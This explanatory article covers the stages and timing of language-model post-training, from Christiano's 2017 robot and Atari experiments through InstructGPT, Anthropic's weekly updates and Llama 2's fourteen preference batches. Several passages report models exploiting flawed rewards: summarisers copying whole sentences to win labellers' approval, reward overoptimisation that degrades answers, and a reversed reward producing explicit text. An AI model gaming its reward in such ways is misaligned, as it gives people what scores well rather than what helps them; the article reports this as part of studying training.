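# How long post-training a frontier language model takes, and where the time goes

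## The stages of post-training and how to measure their time

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining, and it shapes how the model answers and acts. During pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on example answers, gather judgements about which answers are better, apply reinforcement learning, and test the result for capability and safety before releasing it.

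The length of post-training affects both the date of the next release and how long users live with faults in a model's behaviour, since a developer usually has to repeat part of post-training to remove a fault. Published figures on the length of post-training are scattered, and they often measure different things under the same name.

### One request, followed through the stages

In a hypothetical case, users of an assistant often write "summarise the attached contract" but forget to attach it. The model produces a fluent summary of a made-up contract. The developer wants it to reply that no file is attached.

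Contractors, or another model, first write example conversations. In some, the file is missing and the reply points this out, and in others the file is there and the reply summarises it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce these replies. It needs a pretrained model and a finished set of examples, and these sets have become large. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives about one million examples, mostly synthetic, for Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

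Preference data records which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better, information that a fine-tuning example with a single good answer doesn't provide. For instance, one reply about the missing contract might say that there is no file and ask the user to paste the text, while another might apologise and then summarise the imaginary contract anyway. Developers often generate the competing answers with the newly fine-tuned model so that the comparisons cover mistakes it actually makes, but then this stage has to wait for SFT. Labellers can start sooner if they compare answers from older models, though those comparisons are somewhat less relevant.

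The developer next trains a reward model on the preference data. This model scores answers, and its training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. In the classic recipe that Lambert describes, the reward model starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in training), so it depends on both SFT and the preference data.

Reinforcement learning comes after that. The model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. One complete answer, or one complete sequence of actions where the model uses tools, is called a rollout. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of the early recipes, makes these updates in small steps. The quantity that the training maximises is

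average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model can drift towards answers that score well but help nobody. For instance, if the reward model scores the sentence "no file has arrived" too highly, training may produce an assistant that gives this reply to everyone, whether or not they attached a contract.

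Several methods shorten or replace this sequence:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference data directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.
- Rejection sampling generates several answers, keeps the one with the best score and fine-tunes the model on it.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the answer, as in mathematics or code. A program could also check whether a conversation contains a file, so part of the contract problem would suit this method.
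- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for such training. It generates a group of answers to each prompt and rates each one against the group's average.

The developer then evaluates the model. Capability tests show whether it now handles the missing file and still summarises real contracts. Safety tests check for dangerous or deceptive behaviour, including behaviour unrelated to contracts, because training one behaviour can affect others. If the results are acceptable, the developer releases the model, often to a small share of users at first.

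### What has to wait

The critical path is the longest chain of stages that must follow one another. Its length is the shortest time the whole job can take. In the classic recipe, the path runs from example answers to SFT, comparisons, the reward model, reinforcement learning, evaluation of the finished model, and release.

Other work can be done in parallel. Engineers can write safety tests and checking programs while contractors are still writing examples. Engineers can also run several SFT runs with different settings at once, if they have enough GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do the training). Evaluators can test intermediate checkpoints while training continues, although a good result on an earlier checkpoint does not guarantee that the final one will pass.

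Some developers now split the training itself. They train separate specialist models, for mathematics or coding for example, and then merge them into one (Lambert and Timbers, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, 2026). In the merging method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the general model generates its own answers and learns to match the specialists' word probabilities on them. The specialists can train at the same time, but a single merge has to wait for the slowest of them. In the Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert reads out a passage from NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra. The NVIDIA team had developed the specialists and the general model in parallel, and found that models from substantially different training pipelines did not merge well.

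### Four lengths of time

"Training took a week" can refer to at least three different things, and a fourth matters most to users.

Post-training time can be measured over four periods. The final run, which is the training run that produces the released model, is usually the shortest. A round is longer and consists of one pass of collecting data, training and evaluating. A post-training cycle runs from a fixed pretrained model, or an earlier release, to a newly released model. It may contain many rounds, along with experiments that lead nowhere. Correction time is the time from noticing a behaviour fault to users having a model without it. It can be shorter than a full cycle if a small patch is enough, or longer if the first attempt fails.

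Even small projects involve much more than a single training run. In the experiments of *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), one SFT run on a four-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 hours on a four-GPU workstation, while the whole project took roughly 15 days on the same machine. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a paper on code completion, reports 554 submitted jobs in total, including discarded ones. Of these, 427 were evaluations, 31 were completed SFT runs, and 4 were completed runs of DPO or a related method. The other 92 had failed, been superseded or been cancelled.

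For larger efforts the ratio can be far greater. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, part of the print edition of Lambert's textbook, puts the compute for developing a recipe at 10 to 100 times that of the final few training runs, counting experiments, failed runs and parameter searches as development. For Tülu 3, the team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on seven-billion-parameter models. A hundred times the compute need not take a hundred times as many days, though, since many experiments can run side by side.

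### Why GPU-hours do not give elapsed time

Reports often state the size of a training run in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved for one hour. A run of 1,000 GPU-hours might take ten hours on 100 processors or more than four days on ten, so readers can't work out its duration without knowing the number of processors.

GPU-hours can differ between runs far more than elapsed time does, as two small reinforcement learning runs show. *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026) reports training a four-billion-parameter model for 26 hours on four H100 processors, or 104 GPU-hours. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a GRPO run on a model of the same size that took 75 hours on 64 H100s, or 4,800 GPU-hours. The second run used 46 times as many GPU-hours but took less than three times as long. The tasks differed, so this comparison doesn't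 measure efficiency.

Model size is also a weak guide to how long a run takes. On the same 64 processors, the GRPO run took 61 hours for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with nine billion, which is about 50% longer for eleven times the parameters. Doubling the number of rollouts had a much larger effect. A variant of the smallest model's run with twice as many rollouts took 119 hours, up from 61. These times include generating the answers, scoring them, moving data between machines and updating the model.

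Adding processors shortens a run only up to a point, because a model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and more processors do little to speed up a single long answer. GPU-hours also omit time spent away from the processors, such as waiting for the cluster, labelling data or deciding whether to release the model. People are a large part of the effort. Interconnects' *the state of post training 2025* bases its cost estimates for Meta's Llama models primarily on headcount and data.

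A reported "wall-clock time" may not be the time that elapsed from start to finish. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* gives about 142 wall-clock hours and about 1,100 GPU-hours, but the 142 hours are the sum of all the job lengths. Any jobs that ran in parallel would make the elapsed time shorter, and the sum excludes the days researchers spent reading results. The figures still show that evaluation took nearly as long as SFT, at about 62 hours compared with 66.

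### Correction time as a sum

For a known fault, the useful quantity is correction time, and it breaks into six terms:

correction time = detection + diagnosis + data + training + evaluation + release to users

The clock starts when somebody first notices the fault, perhaps in a single complaint. Detection lasts from then until the developer has established that the fault is real and recurs. Diagnosis is the search for its cause: the summaries of missing contracts might come from bad SFT examples, or from a reward model that favours long, confident answers. Data covers writing new examples or collecting new comparisons. Training and evaluation are the stages described above. Release to users runs until the corrected model has reached everyone. (Engineers call this last step a rollout as well, which has nothing to do with the rollouts of reinforcement learning.)

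The sum is correct only if each step starts after the previous one finishes and the first attempt works. If steps overlap, only the time on the critical path counts. If the corrected model fails its evaluation, the developer repeats the data, training and evaluation steps, and each extra round adds to the total.

In a rollback, the developer replaces the released model with an earlier checkpoint, which requires no new data or training. This works only if the earlier checkpoint lacks the fault that prompted the rollback, and it also removes whatever the newer model did better.

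Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correction takes 20 days: two for detection, two for diagnosis, two for data, ten for training, three for evaluation and one for release. If an engineer doubles the speed of training, training takes five days instead of ten, but the whole correction still takes 15.

The general rule is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a stage takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the remaining stages still take 1 − p of the old total and the improved stage takes p/s. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

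1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is 0.5 and s is 2, so the factor is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. If training took no time, the factor would be 2, and the correction would still take ten days because of the other stages.

The share p has to be a share of elapsed time on the critical path. If training uses 90% of a project's GPU-hours but only half of its days, using 0.9 for p instead of 0.5 would greatly overstate the gain. Speeding up a stage off the critical path doesn't shorten the project. For example, if SFT takes two days while labellers spend six on a parallel job, a faster SFT run doesn't change the end date.

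### What developers publish

Public documents leave most of these terms unknown for a leading commercial model. Closed laboratories rarely report how long individual stages take, and Lambert notes that the most complex models have come without full details of their training.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training compute was among the least disclosed topics. The index rightly separates the compute of the final run from compute including experiments. Its indicator on time is less clear, because the indicator's title refers to the final training run while its definition refers to the time required to build the model, and those could differ by months. A Stanford University article on the index (2025) called the industry "systemically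 opaque" about training compute. Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 late.

European regulators can get more information about training time. The EU enacted the Transparency Chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, according to an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy (*General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025). The chapter's *Model Documentation Form* has a training-time field where the company describes the period measured and gives its length in both wall-clock days and hardware days. This keeps duration separate from compute, but the field doesn't break the time down by stage. Only the EU's AI Office receives the exact figures, on request and under confidentiality rules. National authorities receive a range, such as one to three months, and the public receives no figures.

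Most stage times therefore come from open reports on smaller models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account, for a model of 32 billion parameters. The hours in such reports do not transfer to a much larger model on a much larger cluster, but the order of the stages probably does, and so, more loosely, does the large share of time spent on experiments and evaluation. Open reports are most useful for the training term of the correction sum. They contain very little on detection, diagnosis and release, because a research project rarely has complaints from millions of users to sort and can usually publish its model without weeks of outside safety testing.

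## Human comparisons as the slow step, 2017 to 2022

Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human comparisons on simulated robots and Atari games before they applied it to language models. Between 2017 and 2022, the human labor it used grew from an hour of one person's time to thousands of hours from hired teams. Papers from the period are fairly open about what that labor involved.

### Short clips of robots and games

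In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI agents on tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. The robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, in less than an hour.

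The comparisons trained a reward model, which rests on a simple assumption about how people choose:

probability of preferring clip A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Two clips with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and if clip A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The researchers assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on obvious pairs. Because the reward model did the scoring, people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did.

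Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm made the comparisons for most of the standard tasks. They judged 700 pairs for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each pair took three to five seconds on average, so the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. An Atari run lasted about a day on a machine with one GPU and cost roughly $25 in computing. Five hours of labelling came to about $36 at the US minimum wage, so labour was already the larger expense, even though it took less time than the run.

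The contractors had to do their five hours of labelling while the agent trained, so they signed up for slots in a spreadsheet. They labelled quickly at first and then more slowly. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the reward model learned just part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

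Training depended on the contractors' working hours. Progress on one robot task was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. On the Atari games, human labels often worked only about as well as 40% fewer labels generated by a program from the true score. The researchers suggested that an uneven pace of labelling, mistakes and disagreements between contractors may have contributed to this gap.

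### Labelling while a language model trains

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labellers read a passage and chose the best of four continuations or summaries. Offering four answers saved time because a labeller read the passage only once. About 5,000 comparisons were enough for the model to write in a happier or more descriptive style, while the summarising models used up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning step used two million generated answers, so even with 60,000 comparisons there was only one human label for every 33 answers.

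For the summaries, the team collected labels continuously during reinforcement learning. A formula set how many labels the system needed before it could generate answer number n:

labels needed = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels at the start and N is the number planned for the whole run. Halfway through, the bracket equals 1 − 0.25, so three quarters of the remaining N − N₀ labels must already have arrived. If the labellers fell behind this schedule, training paused until they caught up, which put labelling on the critical path.

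Continuous labelling was supposed to keep the reward model accurate as the language model changed, since a reward model trained only on early answers may give wrong scores to later, quite different ones. On the style tasks, labels collected in advance worked just as well. But for summaries, labellers preferred the continuously trained model about 65% of the time over one trained on the same number of labels collected in advance. These results were noisy, and repeating a run with human labellers was expensive, so some of that advantage may have been chance.

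The drawbacks were clearer. Engineers had to run data collection, reward model training and reinforcement learning as one connected system, so a bug in any part would break the whole run. Changing or testing one part at a time was also hard, and they often had to turn off continuous collection to find a fault.

Quality control also suffered. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, had to check their work quickly. By the time it identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

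One such problem affected the final models. Labellers were told to penalise inaccurate summaries, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when it summarised Reddit posts and 98% of the time when it summarised news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases. The researchers took this as a sign that labellers were not judging what the team wanted them to judge, and partly blamed the continuous setting for their failure to catch the problem.

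In another run, a coding error reversed the reward, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had ended. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run that is going wrong.

### The move to large batches

Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting comparisons in batches as a compromise for future work. The developer trains a reward model on one batch, then leaves the reward model unchanged during reinforcement learning. The improved language model writes the answers for the next batch. This gives labellers and their supervisors more time for each batch, and engineers can rerun one stage on its own.

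In OpenAI's next summarising project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues sent large batches of summary pairs to labellers and retrained on all the labels collected so far. They used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters for reinforcement learning. Their published label counts add up to about 10,800 comparisons for the first reward model, 41,900 for the second, 47,100 for the third and 64,700 for the last. They followed no fixed plan and chose which models to sample from as they went.

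A separate experiment shows why one batch of comparisons at the start would not have been enough. The team trained a series of models against an early reward model, letting each move further from its starting point than the last. A little training improved the summaries. With more, people liked the summaries less while the reward model still predicted high ratings, and eventually the summaries it scored higher were the ones people thought were worse. A developer who wants to train past that point needs new human comparisons of the model's newer answers.

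Waiting for twice as many human comparisons would have done little on its own to improve the reward model's accuracy. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%.

The final summaries were much better than those of 2019. Labellers preferred them to human-written summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length, and the new models achieved this without simply copying the source text. The improvement can't all be attributed to batches, because the team also used larger models and supervised labellers more closely.

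The summarization project needed far more compute and labelling time than the Atari experiments. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues reported that labelling the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, compared with a few seconds for a pair of game clips.

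Suppose a developer had 64 processors, and 20 labellers who each worked 40 hours a week. The reinforcement learning run would take five days, and 5,000 hours of labelling would take more than six weeks.

### Recruiting, training and checking labellers

In that example, a developer could halve the six weeks by employing 40 labellers instead of 20, since people can label different pairs at the same time. The difficulty was finding labellers who understood the task and judged the pairs as the researchers would.

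Stiennon and colleagues began by making many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labellers, discussed disagreements with them and drafted instructions for a larger group. They recruited that group through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It also built its own website for the work. Most of this had to happen before the first large batch of comparisons, and much of it in sequence, because the team couldn't train labellers on the instructions until it had written them.

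The comparisons were slow by design. A labeller first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which helped to expose ambiguous wording. The labeller then read the post and rated the two summaries against each other on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool so that the team could compare labellers. Researchers also answered labellers' questions in a chat room, held office hours, sometimes made video calls to talk through disagreements, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

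Agreement rates suggest that this effort succeeded. In the 2019 project, two researchers picked the same answer out of four about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller did so only about 40% of the time. Chance agreement was 25%. The 2020 project offered two options, which raised chance agreement to 50%, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. On a subset of its comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the gap between labellers and researchers had closed.

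Some disagreement remained because the task was subjective. Taking the most common answer from three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This tripled the work for each comparison, so the team usually collected only one label per pair to cover more pairs. Filtering the data afterwards could not replace training labellers beforehand, because removing low-confidence answers, or the answers of weaker labellers, did not improve the reward model and generally made it less accurate.

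Checking labellers also required extra labelling. In the 2019 project, Scale AI tested freelancers on questions with known answers and discarded the work of those who did badly. Ziegler and colleagues noted that in a short training run, this extra labelling could easily exceed what the run itself needed.

OpenAI extended the method from summaries to general requests with InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors took a screening test, which partly measured how well they recognised harmful answers, and then had an induction. They wrote example answers for SFT, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked competing answers for the reward model, which used 33,000.

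To speed up the ranking, the researchers showed each labeller four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts yielded between 198,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, so they are worth less than an equal number of separate judgements.

Labellers who had taken the screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To check the results, OpenAI hired a second group without the test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Screening was evidently not necessary for consistent answers, though it may have helped find people who could handle sensitive prompts. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because it was easier to communicate closely with a few full-time labellers. A larger team would have finished the labelling sooner but would have required more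 hiring and supervision.

InstructGPT also depended on its own earlier versions for training prompts. The researchers wanted to train on real requests, but users of the original GPT-3 seldom wrote plain instructions because that model did not follow them well. Contractors wrote the first prompts, and OpenAI used them to train an initial model with SFT alone. It released that model as a beta in early 2021 and collected prompts from the people who tried it. The paper on the finished method appeared about a year later, in March 2022. Part of that year was spent waiting for users' prompts, but it also included research and writing, so it does not measure the length of the post-training cycle.

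### How little compute InstructGPT needed

InstructGPT took little computing by comparison. Ouyang and colleagues report it in petaflop/s-days for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
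| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Together, the two fine-tuning runs used 64.9 petaflop/s-days, about 1.8% of the compute for pretraining. Reinforcement learning accounted for more than 90% of the fine-tuning compute. The total excludes the reward model, which had only six billion parameters, and all experimental runs. Ouyang and colleagues state that the whole effort, including experiments and data collection, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

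If a cluster needed 30 days for the pretraining, it would complete both fine-tuning runs in 1.8% of that time, or about 13 hours, at the same efficiency. The real figure would probably be higher, because generating answers uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does. Even if the runs took several times that long, a faster cluster would have saved days at most in a project that first had to recruit and train 40 people.

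The results explain why OpenAI accepted the wait for human data. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

Fixing InstructGPT's faults would also have required human labelling. The model sometimes hedged at length when a question had a clear answer. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises, probably because few training prompts contained any. Ouyang and colleagues thought that labellers could greatly reduce both faults by writing prompts designed to provoke them. Each correction would then have needed new labels, a new reward model and another round of reinforcement learning, and the labelling would have taken longer than the computing.

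### Anthropic's weekly updates

A month after the InstructGPT paper, the AI company Anthropic described a much more regular schedule in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It updated its reward models and the models trained by reinforcement learning about once a week, using fresh human feedback. Anthropic called this an "iterated online mode", though it was closer to the batches of the 2020 summarising project than to the continuous system of 2019, in which people had to label fast enough to keep up with a training run in progress.

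Bai and colleagues found that the weekly updates efficiently improved both the models and the datasets. The data probably improved because better models gave labellers better answers to compare. These comparisons train the reward model to distinguish good answers from very good ones, which older comparisons rarely cover. Fresh comparisons also reduce the risk that training against an outdated reward model will make answers worse, as OpenAI's researchers found with summaries in 2020.

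A week is short for a round that includes human labelling, and it is possible only once trained labellers and a working interface are in place. The weekly figure therefore leaves out the slow preparation that the OpenAI papers describe, and it covers only one round of a post-training cycle. For a known fault, however, a standing team of labellers removes the longest wait, because new comparisons can begin as soon as somebody has worked out what to ask. Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches for Llama 2 in 2023, and developers later used feedback written by models to reduce human labelling.

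## Llama 2 and its fourteen weekly batches, 2023

A year after Anthropic described its weekly updates, Meta ran a similar schedule on a much larger scale for Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta released the models on 18 July 2023 after spending roughly $20 million on preference data, according to Latent Space's podcast episode *Llama 2*. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain how Meta turned the pretrained models into an assistant called Llama 2-Chat. They list the human comparisons in each batch and report how long one step of reinforcement learning took.

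### The calendar

Meta dates the training of Llama 2, including pretraining, to between January and July 2023. It collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which would take up about half of that period if no week was skipped. Meta's paper doesn't date the batches, but some of the fine-tuning data is as recent as July. If the last batch arrived early that month, the first arrived in early April.

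Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leaders, told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that his post-training team had started from Llama 1, the previous model, so some of the early work probably ran in parallel with the pretraining of Llama 2. He said that existing research gave no guidance at the scale Meta planned. The team therefore had to set its own schedule without knowing how often to retrain the model or whether it needed 100,000 labels or ten million.

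The first plan was to buy another 100,000 written answers for supervised fine-tuning and only a few comparisons. A few weeks into the project, an evaluation showed that the model's answers were usually better than those of Meta's paid writers. The writers could still tell which of two answers was better, so Meta stopped at 27,540 written examples and spent its labelling budget on comparisons.

Labellers had to pass four tests, which covered reading and writing, sensitive topics, grading other people's answers, and writing at least six answers that Meta's staff then marked. Meta kept adding labellers during the project, so new recruits could take the tests while others were working.

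### From 5,561 comparisons a week to 249,356

For each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose the better one. The labeller also rated the difference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Many comparisons came from the middle of a conversation, so the labeller also had to consider the earlier messages.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per example |
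|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |
| All 14 | 1,418,091 | 799 |

The seventh batch alone contained more comparisons than the roughly 64,700 used to train OpenAI's last summarising reward model in 2020. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth in batch size to new labellers joining and existing ones working faster as they got used to the task.

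The batches grew so much that the first seven contained only a fifth of all the comparisons, while the last four contained 55%. In the early weeks, Meta added about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so it could train a usable reward model before its own labellers had delivered much data.

Weekly delivery is common when developers buy comparisons from labelling companies. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as lasting six weeks and costing about $500,000. The first weeks are spent mostly on settling the instructions, and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Labelling companies plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a buyer whose training code isn't ready can't easily postpone the work, and the comparisons lose value if the team can't use them soon.

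### Why each better model needed new comparisons

A reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on. OpenAI had already run into this limit in its summarising project in 2020. Touvron and colleagues warn that accuracy "can quickly degrade" as the chat model's answers change. Before each new round of tuning, they therefore collected comparisons of answers from the latest chat models.

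The rounds had to run one after another because each depended on the model from the previous one. The team needed comparisons to train a reward model, the reward model to train a better chat model, and the better chat model to produce answers for the next comparisons. Hiring more labellers could shorten the labelling, but they couldn't start comparing a model's answers until that model had been trained.

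In the example of the assistant with the missing contract, early comparisons are between a reply that invents a contract and one that points out that no file is attached. Once the model always notices the missing file, labellers have to choose between two honest replies, perhaps a curt one and a more helpful one. A reward model trained on the early comparisons has learned little about that choice.

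A very large set of comparisons at the start would not necessarily have solved this, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If a reward model can't reproduce people's preferences exactly, training finds the approximation that best fits the answers in the data, but a different approximation would fit other answers better. The reward model can therefore be wrong about new answers even after training on unlimited comparisons of old ones.

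Old comparisons are still useful alongside new ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares training the reward model on only the latest batch with training it on all batches so far. Using all the batches should bring the reward model closer to people's real preferences and make it harder for the chat model to exploit its mistakes. Meta trained its final helpfulness reward model on all the helpfulness comparisons it had collected.

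The developer also has to decide how long to train before asking for new comparisons. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), stopping too early wastes information in the labels, while training for too long leads the model towards answers that the reward model can't judge reliably. Meta produced five successive models from its 14 batches, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), or about one for every three batches. The Llama 2 paper doesn't specify which batches went into which model.

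Later research has tried to reduce this dependence on fresh labels. The method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting the reward model to the chat model's current answers during PPO. In the paper's experiments, this sped up training and gave better results on a separate test set. This might let a developer wait longer between batches, but Meta had no equivalent in 2023.

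### Comparisons of increasingly similar answers

As the chat model improved, labellers more often had to choose between two good answers. The share of pairs they rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Bai and colleagues had already worried that reinforcement learning would make a model's answers, and therefore the comparisons, less varied. To keep the two answers different, Meta took them from two versions of the model and varied the randomness of the sampling.

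The reward models also did worse on close pairs. Meta held back 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing and measured how often a reward model scored the labeller's chosen answer higher. The table gives the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model on helpfulness comparisons and of the safety reward model on safety comparisons.

| Labeller's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
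|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, the reward models did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Labellers also disagreed more about these pairs, and no reward model can reliably predict choices on which people disagree. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on pairs with clear differences matters most for improving the chat model. Yet such pairs made up a shrinking share of successive batches, while the average example nearly doubled in length.

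The team used the labellers' ratings in training as well. Its formula for the error on each pair was

error = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − margin)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In one version, the margin was 3 for a "significantly better" answer and fell to 0 for a "negligibly better" one, so training pushed the scores furthest apart where labellers saw the largest difference. Accuracy rose slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% on average.

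The reward model's accuracy had not levelled off after 14 batches of comparisons, so Meta could probably have trained a better one by collecting data for more weeks.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for building a bomb would help the person who asked but would be unsafe. Labellers followed separate guidelines for the helpfulness and safety comparisons, and for safety they wrote prompts intended to provoke bad answers.

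Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each answer. The team used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it.

Training a second reward model takes more compute but doesn't have to lengthen a round, because both models can train at the same time. Labelling is harder to do in parallel, since an hour a labeller spends on safety can't be spent on helpfulness.

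### Rejection sampling, and PPO after V4

Up to V4, the team used only rejection sampling after SFT. The 70-billion-parameter model generated the answers, and the best reward model then available scored them. The team also trained the smaller models on the highest-scoring answers, so those models didn't need their own sampling, but their training had to wait for the largest model's output.

After V4, the team added PPO, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced. Rejection sampling is easier to run in parallel, because all the answers come from one fixed model and a developer can spread the work over as many processors as are free. PPO updates the model after each group of answers and uses the updated model to write the next group, so each iteration has to wait for the previous one to finish.

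### How long the PPO runs took

Touvron and colleagues trained each model for 200 to 400 PPO iterations. On the 70-billion-parameter model, an iteration took about 330 seconds on average:

200 × 330 seconds = 66,000 seconds, or about 18 hours

400 × 330 seconds = 132,000 seconds, or about 37 hours

At 37 hours, even the longest PPO run would fit into less than a quarter of one labelling week. If the five models were spread evenly over the 14 weeks, each had nearly 20 days, so making PPO instantaneous would have shortened such a round by at most a day and a half, or about 8%.

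PPO also generated a modest number of answers. The longest run, with 400 iterations of 512 answers each, produced 204,800. In the last week of labelling alone, people compared 249,356 pairs, so they read more than twice that many answers.

The team had split the model across many processors to train it, which made generating answers during PPO about 20 times slower. Engineers fixed this by copying the complete model to each machine before generation and clearing it from memory afterwards. If we assume, for illustration, that generation took half of each 330-second iteration after the fix, then without the fix an iteration would have taken nearly an hour. At that rate, 400 iterations of reinforcement learning would have taken about 16 days, longer than two weeks of labelling.

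### Work outside the PPO runs

The 37 hours exclude reward model training, rejection sampling, evaluation and failed runs, for which the paper gives no durations. The team tested many data mixtures for the two reward models, and each new version of the chat model started again from the pretrained model, so the team had to repeat fine-tuning too. Together, these stages could easily have taken longer than PPO. The calculation therefore makes PPO an unlikely cause of delay, but it doesn't show how much of each round the team spent waiting for labels.

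Touvron and colleagues saved some evaluation time by using the reward models to choose between experimental versions and reserving human evaluation for the major ones. In the comparison with other companies' models, three people judged each pair of answers on more than 4,000 prompts.

The team also used the weekly labelling to test new models. When a new model was ready, it and the previous model both answered the prompts in the next batch. The labellers' choices then showed how often people preferred the new model, without any extra labelling.

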